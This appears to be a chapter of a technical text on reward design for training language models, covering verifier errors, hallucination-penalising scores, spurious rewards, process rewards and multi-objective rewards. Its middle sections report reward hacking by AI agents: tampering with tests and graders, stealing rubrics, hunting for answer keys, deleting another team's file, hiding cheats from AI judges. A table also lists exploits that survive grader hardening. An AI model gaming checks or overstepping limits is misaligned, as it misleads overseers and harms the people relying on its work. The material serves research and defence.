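A correct answer earns full credit even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. For example, a policy that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Lucky guesses are less of a problem, because the same reasoning will also come before wrong guesses on other problems, and those will cancel out what it gained. But a faulty method that happens to work on most of the training problems will keep being rewarded.

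Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, found a model that scored well on a safety test because it misunderstood the game. They converted a set of small grid-based games into text, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one game, the hidden score was high if an agent did not resist being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, about the maximum. In its written reasoning, it mistook the square that triggers a shutdown for an object to collect. It walked onto the square and, once the shutdown came, concluded that it had picked the object up.

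The opposite error is to reject a correct answer because of its form. If the answer key contains 0.5, a crude program may mark "1/2" or "50 per cent" as wrong. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, but the program rejects two of them for their form. The two it accepts get +1.73, while the two it rejects get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. In mathematics, this error mostly teaches the policy a format. It does more harm in programming, where a test may accept only one design when the instructions allowed several.

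Automatic checks also miss qualities they weren't written to measure. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, but neither fault lowered its reward. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for sticking to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

### The cost of guessing

If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model that is 30 per cent confident of an answer has an expected score of 0.3 for giving it and zero for writing "I don't know". Guessing therefore has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most leading benchmarks score answers this way, and that this helps to explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

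They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with 1 point for a correct one and none for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a guess at 30 per cent confidence has an expected score of −0.4. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the same guess has an expected score of −1.8.

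Kalai and colleagues were mainly concerned with benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. In a group with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", right-or-wrong scoring gives "I don't know" an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, "I don't know" gets +0.44, while correct answers get +1.60 and wrong ones −0.73.

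The penalty can cause two problems in training. First, the policy must already admit ignorance sometimes, because if none of the eight answers does so, there is no admission to reinforce. Second, a high threshold can stop a policy from learning to solve hard problems. If it solves a problem 10 per cent of the time and the threshold is 0.5, an attempt scores −0.8 on average. The policy learns to decline, and then stops producing the occasional correct answers it could have learned from.

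### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with rewards that should have taught it nothing. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by about 21 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by about 24 points, compared with about 29 points for rewarding correct answers.

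These gains often failed to appear in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to the fact that Qwen often reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, even before reinforcement learning. Its answers were more accurate when they included code. Training raised the share of such answers from 65 to over 90 per cent, even with useless rewards.

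A random reward favours no answer on average, so something else must have caused the model's shift towards this habit. The researchers pointed to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a 20 per cent limit, a token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, while one at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08 because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens more than for likely ones, and random updates drift towards what the model already does. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

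A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence that the reward taught Qwen any mathematics. Researchers who test a new reward need to compare it with random rewards and use more than one model family. Accurate rewards are still useful, since they produced the largest gain on Qwen and worked on models that random rewards did not help. The finding also does not show that a useless reward can teach a model something new, because the explanation depends on a skill that Qwen already had.

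### Cheating on tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests use the inputs 2, 9 and 17. A policy can write a general method or a lookup table with the three right answers. If it can edit files, it can also change the tests or the software that runs them. All of these earn the same reward, so experimenters need another way to tell them apart.

One way to measure how often models cheat on tests is to make the tests impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. GPT-5 passed more than half of the altered tasks that came from real software projects.

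Researchers can also measure cheating by planting a shortcut that leaves a trace when a model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, so software can count the cheats without a human or AI reviewer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with more natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby data or tampering with a function used in the evaluation. In 72 per cent of the cases of cheating, the models justified it in their written reasoning. A forum post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, reports that earlier systems mostly stumbled on exploits by trial and error, whereas recent models often work out how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose.

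Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This is consistent with group-relative training, which rewards cheating most when honest attempts fail, but the experiment does not show how the models learned to cheat.

Models also look for answers outside the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several cases:

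- Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.
- Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, another programming benchmark. The evaluation organisation METR reported that it used various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software.
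- On a web-research benchmark, the same model sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the encoded answers online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

If a test passes whether a model writes a fix itself or finds an existing one, using that test as a training reward teaches the model to search for fixes. Searching can be good practice for a working programmer, but it will not help the model when nobody has written a fix.

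These figures all come from finished models, but Çağatan and Zhao also trained small models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward in their grid games. Training raised that reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. They attribute this to the models being competent enough at the start to find a rewarding routine quickly, after which they stopped exploring before discovering the safer one. Assigning credit more finely, prompting the models to explore and adding an incentive for more varied actions did not solve the problem. In their boat race game, GPT-5-mini, without further training, stepped on and off a single scoring square instead of going round the course, a strategy much like the one the agent in CoastRunners found ten years earlier.

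### Forecasting when cheating takes over

Developers who cannot remove every loophole may want to know how long they can train before the policy exploits one. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts cheat. It records 325 training runs of models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with two known loopholes.

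The initial rate of cheating poorly predicted the onset, and some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all affected the onset, which also varied by chance between runs with identical settings.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that ignores the model's parameters. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of three kinds of behaviour: a correct solution, a cheat and anything else. At each step, it draws a batch of behaviours $B_t$ from the current probabilities $S_t$ and updates them. In simplified form, the rule is

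$$S_{t+1}\;\propto\;\alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t)$$

The first term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies by multiplying the probability of each by its own factor, and the second term adds new tendencies. Both terms depend on the whole batch, so a cheat that succeeds on one problem can make cheating more likely on others. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the results of eight unseen training plans for the larger one.

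The simulator's forecast of the median onset of cheating was off by 11.3 per cent on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same plan was off by 23.5 per cent, because individual runs vary so much. The simulator also ranked the plans by risk better than the real runs did (a correlation of 0.85 against 0.67). When Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the problems, training lasted 96.6 per cent longer before cheating took over.

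Moving from easy problems to hard ones made cheating start earlier, and so did allowing more attempts per problem. If a policy cheats 1 per cent of the time, 16 attempts have a 15 per cent chance of including a cheat, and 64 attempts have a 47 per cent chance. Reducing the number of attempts, however, also makes the policy less likely to find rare correct solutions. The simulator requires earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that recognises the cheat, so it cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has noticed.

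### Comparing current models

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a reward-hacking comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

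Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page and *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Fakti.bg's news report on the launch.

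| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences between the models that cheat least mean little. A model would average 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large to explain this way, and the spread among Google's models suggests that a developer's name is a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats.

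Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the items private so that they stay out of training data. The company says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls its findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. It has ties to companies that make models. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, and the 2 December changelog credits Meta on the reward-hacking test. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't show that the results are biased, but outsiders would find it hard to check because the test items are private.

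Cheating rates are much higher on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for Gemini and DeepSeek and 78 per cent for Grok. Muse Spark had the second-lowest rate, so any OpenAI model in that comparison must have cheated at least 39 per cent of the time. Any such model may have been older than GPT-6.2 Astra, or the tasks may have offered different temptations to cheat. A model's rate on one set of tasks is weak evidence of how often it cheats in general.

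Both benchmarks test finished models, after the developer has chosen which version to release and may have trained it further to discourage cheating. A low rate of hacking is therefore compatible with a great deal of it during training. Nor does a low rate guarantee little hacking in the next round of training, since Deng and colleagues found that a policy that rarely cheats at the start can discover an exploit and amplify it quickly. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that evaluators may also have to deal with hacking strategies a model learned during training.

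### Hardening the grader

The first repair is to keep the agent away from the grading process. When the agent finishes, the developer's software can copy only its permitted files into a fresh environment, restore the original tests and run them there. Different exploits require different measures, and each measure leaves something open:

| Exploit | Repair | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
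| Editing or deleting the tests | Restore the originals before grading | A lookup table of the expected answers |
| Changing the software that runs the tests | Grade in a separate environment | Submitted code that interferes with the tests while it runs |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | Keep other tests hidden | Errors that the hidden tests also miss |
| Copying a published fix | Block the internet and remove later versions of the project | A fix that the model remembers from pretraining |

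In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, basic hardening of the tasks cut the rate of exploitation by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 per cent, without reducing success on them. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The test covered shortcuts that Thaman had anticipated, and the models did not train further on the hardened tasks, which would have given them more chances to find other weaknesses. Deng and colleagues warn that hardening becomes more difficult as training environments grow more complex, and cite the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that nobody can close every loophole in advance.

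*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating by agents on programming problems: hidden tests, an AI judge that reviewed the work, and a check for edited test files. The agents worked in an environment where they could easily write in the expected outputs or edit the test files. The researchers also reviewed cases by hand. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. Hidden tests brought only a minimal improvement, even though they should catch a lookup table, which has no entry for a new input.

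A failed hidden test is weak evidence of cheating, since a genuine attempt with a bug fails it too. But neither cheating nor buggy code should get full credit, so hidden tests may be more useful for computing a reward than for detecting cheating. The tests must not check details that the instructions never mentioned, or they will penalize correct solutions.

Stronger checkers can reduce both kinds of error. A program that tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal will accept "1/2" for 0.5, and randomly generated test inputs are harder to memorise than a fixed list. Some developers use a language model to compare an answer with the answer key, which handles unusual wording better. But this brings back the weaknesses of AI judges, some of which have accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct solution. It is safer to let a strict program decide the cases it can and send only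 the doubtful ones to a language model.

Developers can also use an AI judge to withhold the reward from solutions that pass by cheating, but Deng and colleagues caution that this may teach the policy to hide its cheating from the judge. In experiments that involved no training, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that most agents who could see their teammates' submissions copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

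### Telling the model not to cheat

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt, and its wording clearly matters. In Vaid's experiments, when the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a set of four scenarios connected with Redwood Research, found that behaviour was highly sensitive to variations in the prompt, from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat". Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

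Automatic checks work less well when the agent has no honest way to succeed. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes a course project that gave four leading models 24 versions of a simple sorting task, with varying threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the agents often rigged the evaluation, even if the prompt explicitly forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest.

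An agent may also cheat because nobody told it the goal, which is easier to fix. Çağatan and Zhao normally withheld the purpose of their games. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The instruction solved only part of the problem, since a related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 without it.

Telling a model not to use one exploit may not stop it from using others. Efroni's benchmark tests this by varying how much the prompt reveals about the planted shortcut, sometimes revealing nothing. In an Anthropic study covered in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, models that learned to cheat during training despite strict warnings became more misaligned than models that were allowed to cheat.

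## Rewards for single steps and for several goals at once

Suppose a policy works through an algebra problem in ten steps and makes its only mistake in step 7. A program that checks the final answer gives the solution a zero, and group-relative training then makes every token in it less likely, including those in the six correct steps. The credit-assignment problem is to work out how much each part of a response contributed to the result. It is worst on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error somewhere. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that one more failure on such a problem gives little information about what went wrong.

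A process reward scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it, while an outcome reward scores only the final result. Process rewards can change what training reinforces, because a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning no longer earns full credit.

### Step labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, and used each to choose among 96 solutions to every test problem. The error rate for final answers was 14.1 per cent with step labels and 14.8 per cent with outcome labels. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.5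 per cent contained a faulty step with step labels and 4.4 per cent with outcome labels, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty caused by disagreement between raters.

The outcome-trained reward model did well because it had learned to recognise bad steps. Its predictions matched the step labels better than the outcome labels it had trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to their dataset. The difference was larger without any reward model. A model trained only on final-answer checks reached 19.8 per cent of its correct answers through faulty reasoning, compared with 11.4 per cent for a model fine-tuned on human-written solutions, although the two models had similar rates of wrong final answers.

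Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems and far more labels. Labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest process reward model, because the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. In smaller experiments, this selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

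A solution's score was the product of the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem was correct for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions was correct for 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent with an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent with a majority vote.

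The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, labeled by the large process reward model. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues attribute the smaller difference found at DeepMind to its use of fewer step labels. However, they did not train a policy on their process rewards. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process rewards often work better than outcome rewards for choosing among solutions or guiding a search, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

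### Step labels from completed solutions

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them. From the end of step $t$, a model completes the solution $N$ times, and the label is the share of completions that reach the known answer:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{N}$$

Labelling every step this way takes many completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, reduces the number by using binary search to find the first error. If completions from the middle step succeed, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first. A 16-step solution then needs about four checks.

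The labels are noisy because they measure the chance of future success, while a process reward is supposed to measure whether a step is correct. Suppose a completing model makes eight attempts from a correct step in a very hard problem, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that all eight fail, making the step look wrong, is 43 per cent. If the step is wrong but the model notices and recovers 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, making the step look correct, is 57 per cent.

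Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured the damage at Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained reward models on three kinds of labels and tested whether each model could find the first error in a solution or recognise that there was none. The scores below are harmonic means of the accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions:

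| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Grade-school problems | Hardest problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Completions gave the best labels for easy problems but by far the worst for hard ones, where a process reward would be most useful. The researchers then kept only the solutions for which completions and the AI judge placed the first error at the same step. Training on these solutions, about 40 per cent of the total, worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on a larger filtered set scored 73.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that read the solutions and looked for errors, scored 87.9, so a capable judge may be a better source of step rewards if the developer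 can afford to run it. *SCAN* (2025) still uses labels from completions but tries to make them cheaper to produce and to make learning from them more tolerant of noise.

Outside mathematics, a correct step is often harder to define. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a model that searches for documents before answering, using step labels from the open model QwQ-32B. The research team labelled 50 of its records by hand and agreed with 84 per cent of the step labels. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried step rewards from AI judges, rules that matched intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty, with several ways of dividing text into steps. None gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets, and the more plausible rewards suited only one kind of problem.

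*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned process reward brings back the weaknesses that verifiable rewards had removed. It proposes building solutions from operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check each step. It is hard for a step with the wrong type of output to pass this check, but a step that passes can still be a poor idea.

### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

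Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of the rewards for each step. Ten steps that score 0.9 each total 9, while three equally good steps total 2.7. A policy can therefore raise its reward by splitting its work into smaller steps or adding steps that do nothing. Taking the lowest step score gives 0.9 in both cases. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives 0.35 for ten steps and 0.73 for three, which favours the shorter solution.

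Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this padding when they added step scores to a reward for correct answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy was less accurate than one trained with the correctness reward alone. It wrote many tiny steps, some just one word or an emoji. The reward model did not reliably give these worthless steps low scores. Some scored as low as 0.12, but others scored much higher. Because the scores were summed, every positive score raised the total, which reached 146.42 for one response.

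They proposed two repairs, and in their experiments both made training more stable. Clip uses a threshold $\eta$ and replaces a step's score $r$ with

$$\min(r-\eta,\;0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.5 gets −0.3. Padding a response with extra steps can no longer raise the total, but an empty response also gets 0, so training still needs the reward for a correct answer. Delta uses the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. When these differences are added up, the scores in between cancel out, so the total stays bounded however many steps the policy writes.

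Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, the first three get −0.6 and the last gets 0.

With summed scores, training collapsed by the 25th update. The reward model gave high scores to planning steps and low scores to the faulty calculations that followed, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. By the 80th update, its average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. With the minimum score instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates.

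Around the 270th update, however, the policy began to reply with "Thank you." or with nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether anything follows, and "Thank you." contains no error. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. They also tried comparing each step's score with the average step score of other responses, but this penalised solutions for having more steps, and the policy began writing a single very long step. How developers combine and compare step scores can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the scores.

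### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping, which would have given the boat in CoastRunners no net credit for going in circles, also guarantees that padding earns nothing extra. For a language model, the potential $\Phi(s)$ of a partial response $s$ could be the estimated chance that the solution will succeed from there. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns an extra reward of

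$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, and Yang and colleagues note that developers usually set it to 1 for language models. Every potential except the first and last then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so over a response of $T$ steps

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every finished response must have the same potential, normally zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change the best policy.

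Suppose the chance of success starts at 0.3, rises to 0.6, stays there during a useless step and rises to 0.9 before the response ends. The extra rewards are 0.3, 0, 0.3 and −0.9, which total −0.3. The extra rewards for any other response to that prompt would also total −0.3. If the developer left out the final −0.9, responses that merely looked promising at the end would keep their extra reward, and the best policy could change.

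The guarantee covers only the optimal policy, which real training does not reach, so a good potential can speed up learning and a bad one can steer the policy in the wrong direction. Shaping also preserves the faults of the original reward. If that reward checks only the final answer, the best policy under shaping can still reach it by invalid reasoning. A developer who wants sound reasoning for its own sake has to change the objective, and errors in the step scores can then change the best policy too.

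### Rewards for single tokens

The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation provides a reward for each token without any step labels. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

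Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled a token's probability, that token's reward is 0.069. Adding up the token rewards within a step gives a process reward, even if the only labels are for whether whole responses were right.

These token rewards spread the outcome reward over the response without adding a separate judgement of each step. For the best policy, they add up to $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the original reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, much as in potential-based shaping. A fluent but invalid step that usually leads to correct answers can therefore receive a high reward.

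The implicit process reward models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested were poor at finding errors, averaging about 31, against 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. In more than 40 per cent of responses, they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, as one would expect of an outcome reward model. Such rewards may still help in training. A policy trained with both implicit rewards and checks of the final answer averaged 48.9 per cent on the five benchmarks that Cheng and colleagues used, against 48.3 per cent for their own policy trained on final answers alone. The training recipes also differed, so the implicit rewards may not explain this small gap.

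### Separate rewards for separate goals

A response can be correct at every step and still fail on another quality, such as safety. For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict and a single model might struggle to learn both. Training used the safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit unsafe content or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety would therefore get a reward of 0.1. A plain average would give it 0.5, because the high helpfulness score would offset the low safety score.

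Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats safety as a limit. A reward model scores helpfulness, $r$, a cost model scores harm, $c$, and training seeks the most helpful policy whose average cost stays within a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

To train on this, the developer combines the two into one objective with a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$:

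$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-d\big)$$

The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, when the average is below the limit. The developer chooses a tolerable level of harm, and training finds the weight that achieves it. But a limit on the average allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones. If 90 per cent of responses have a cost of −1 and 10 per cent have a cost of 9, the average is zero. The cost model is also a proxy, so a policy can meet the limit by finding harmful answers to which the model assigns too low a cost.

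A reward that combines several goals needs a weight for each, and the right weights can depend on the prompt. Safety should count for much more in a question about explosives than in one about fractions. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 interpretable scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained it on ratings, which show how much better one response is than another. A second, small network uses the prompt to set the weights of the scores, which add up to one.

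Most of the scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers corrected each score $r_i$ before combining them:

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. On RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled response pairs, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. ArmoRM did better than that model on difficult chat, safety and reasoning, but slightly worse on ordinary chat.

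A developer can see from the scores and weights why ArmoRM prefers one answer, which would not be visible from a single number. The explanation is only partial, because the small network learned its weights from ordinary preference pairs and may have learned their biases too. A policy in training will write responses unlike those in the reference dataset, and the correction for verbosity may not hold for them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested how well ArmoRM ranks responses, but not how well it trains a policy.

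### What a weighted sum never chooses

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a balanced one scores 0.45 on each. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, their weighted scores are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.45. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the balanced answer never ranks first. With a KL penalty, the policy still gives the balanced answer some of the time, but the order of the scores doesn't change. With equal weights, equal reference probabilities and $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy gives the balanced answer 23 per cent of the time and each extreme 38 per cent.

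The sum is right on average, because choosing between the two extremes at random gives an average of 0.5 on both goals, which is higher than 0.45. But each user gets an answer that fails completely on one goal, which matters a great deal if that goal is safety.

A limit on the average does not make the policy choose the balanced answer either. Suppose the policy must average at least 0.4 for safety and should otherwise be as helpful as possible. Giving the safe extreme 40 per cent of the time and the helpful extreme 60 per cent meets the limit with an average helpfulness of 0.6, which is still higher than the balanced answer's. To select the balanced answer, the developer has to judge each response separately, for example by requiring at least 0.4 on both goals or by using the lower of the two scores as the reward.

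Someone must choose the pass-or-fail threshold, and a small scoring error near it can decide whether a response gets any credit. If every response in a group falls short, the policy has nothing to learn from. Using the lower score as the reward distinguishes between failures, but it ignores improvements in the goal with the higher score, and it makes sense only if 0.4 for safety is as bad as 0.4 for helpfulness. Developers also use thresholds to keep answers short. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that withholds reward from answers longer than a target length, which changes during training.

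Developers can also let users set the weights, for instance by training one policy on many combinations of weights and including the chosen weights in its prompt. This suits matters of taste better than safety, where a user's choice may harm other people. Covering the combinations takes more training, and because every setting is still a weighted sum, no choice of weights would rank the balanced answer first. People may also want something that training left out. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) tests for this by training a small model on mixtures of ArmoRM's scores and evaluating it on five scores, three of which were not used in training.

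### Combining rewards within a group

Group-relative training adds another choice, because a developer can combine the rewards before or after comparing the responses. Cheng and colleagues adapted GRPO to use a check of the final answer alongside step scores by standardising each reward separately and adding the results. In simplified form, the advantage of response $i$ at token $t$ is

$$A_{i,t}=\frac{v_i-\operatorname{mean}(v)}{\operatorname{std}(v)}+\frac{p_{i,t}-\operatorname{mean}(p)}{\operatorname{std}(p)}$$

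where $v_i$ is the result of the check and $p_{i,t}$ is the total of the transformed step scores from that token onwards.

Separate standardisation stops a reward with a large scale from drowning out the other, but it can also magnify trivial differences. Suppose four answers get a correctness reward and a style score:

| Correctness | Style | Advantage if added first | Advantage if standardised separately |
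|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.98 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | +1.02 | +2 |
| 0 | 0.52 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.02 | −2 |

In the last column, a difference of 0.02 in style cancels the whole difference between a right and a wrong answer. Subtracting an average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this problem, but the developer must then choose sensible scales. Cheng and colleagues preferred such a method for their main experiments, though the variants performed similarly for the first 150 updates.

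The researchers' best policies were trained with step scores on about 8,000 problems and known answers to a tenth of them. With the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this combination averaged 53.3 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 48.3 per cent for a policy trained with known answers to all the problems and no step scores. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, on which accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 per cent. On the other four, the combination averaged 46.0 per cent and the policy without step scores 45.3 per cent. The combination also beat the better single reward by 2.0 and 2.7 points on two other models, so it probably helps, though the researchers reported the best saved version from each run. Policies trained with step scores needed only about 30 per cent as many updates to match the accuracy of the policy trained without them.

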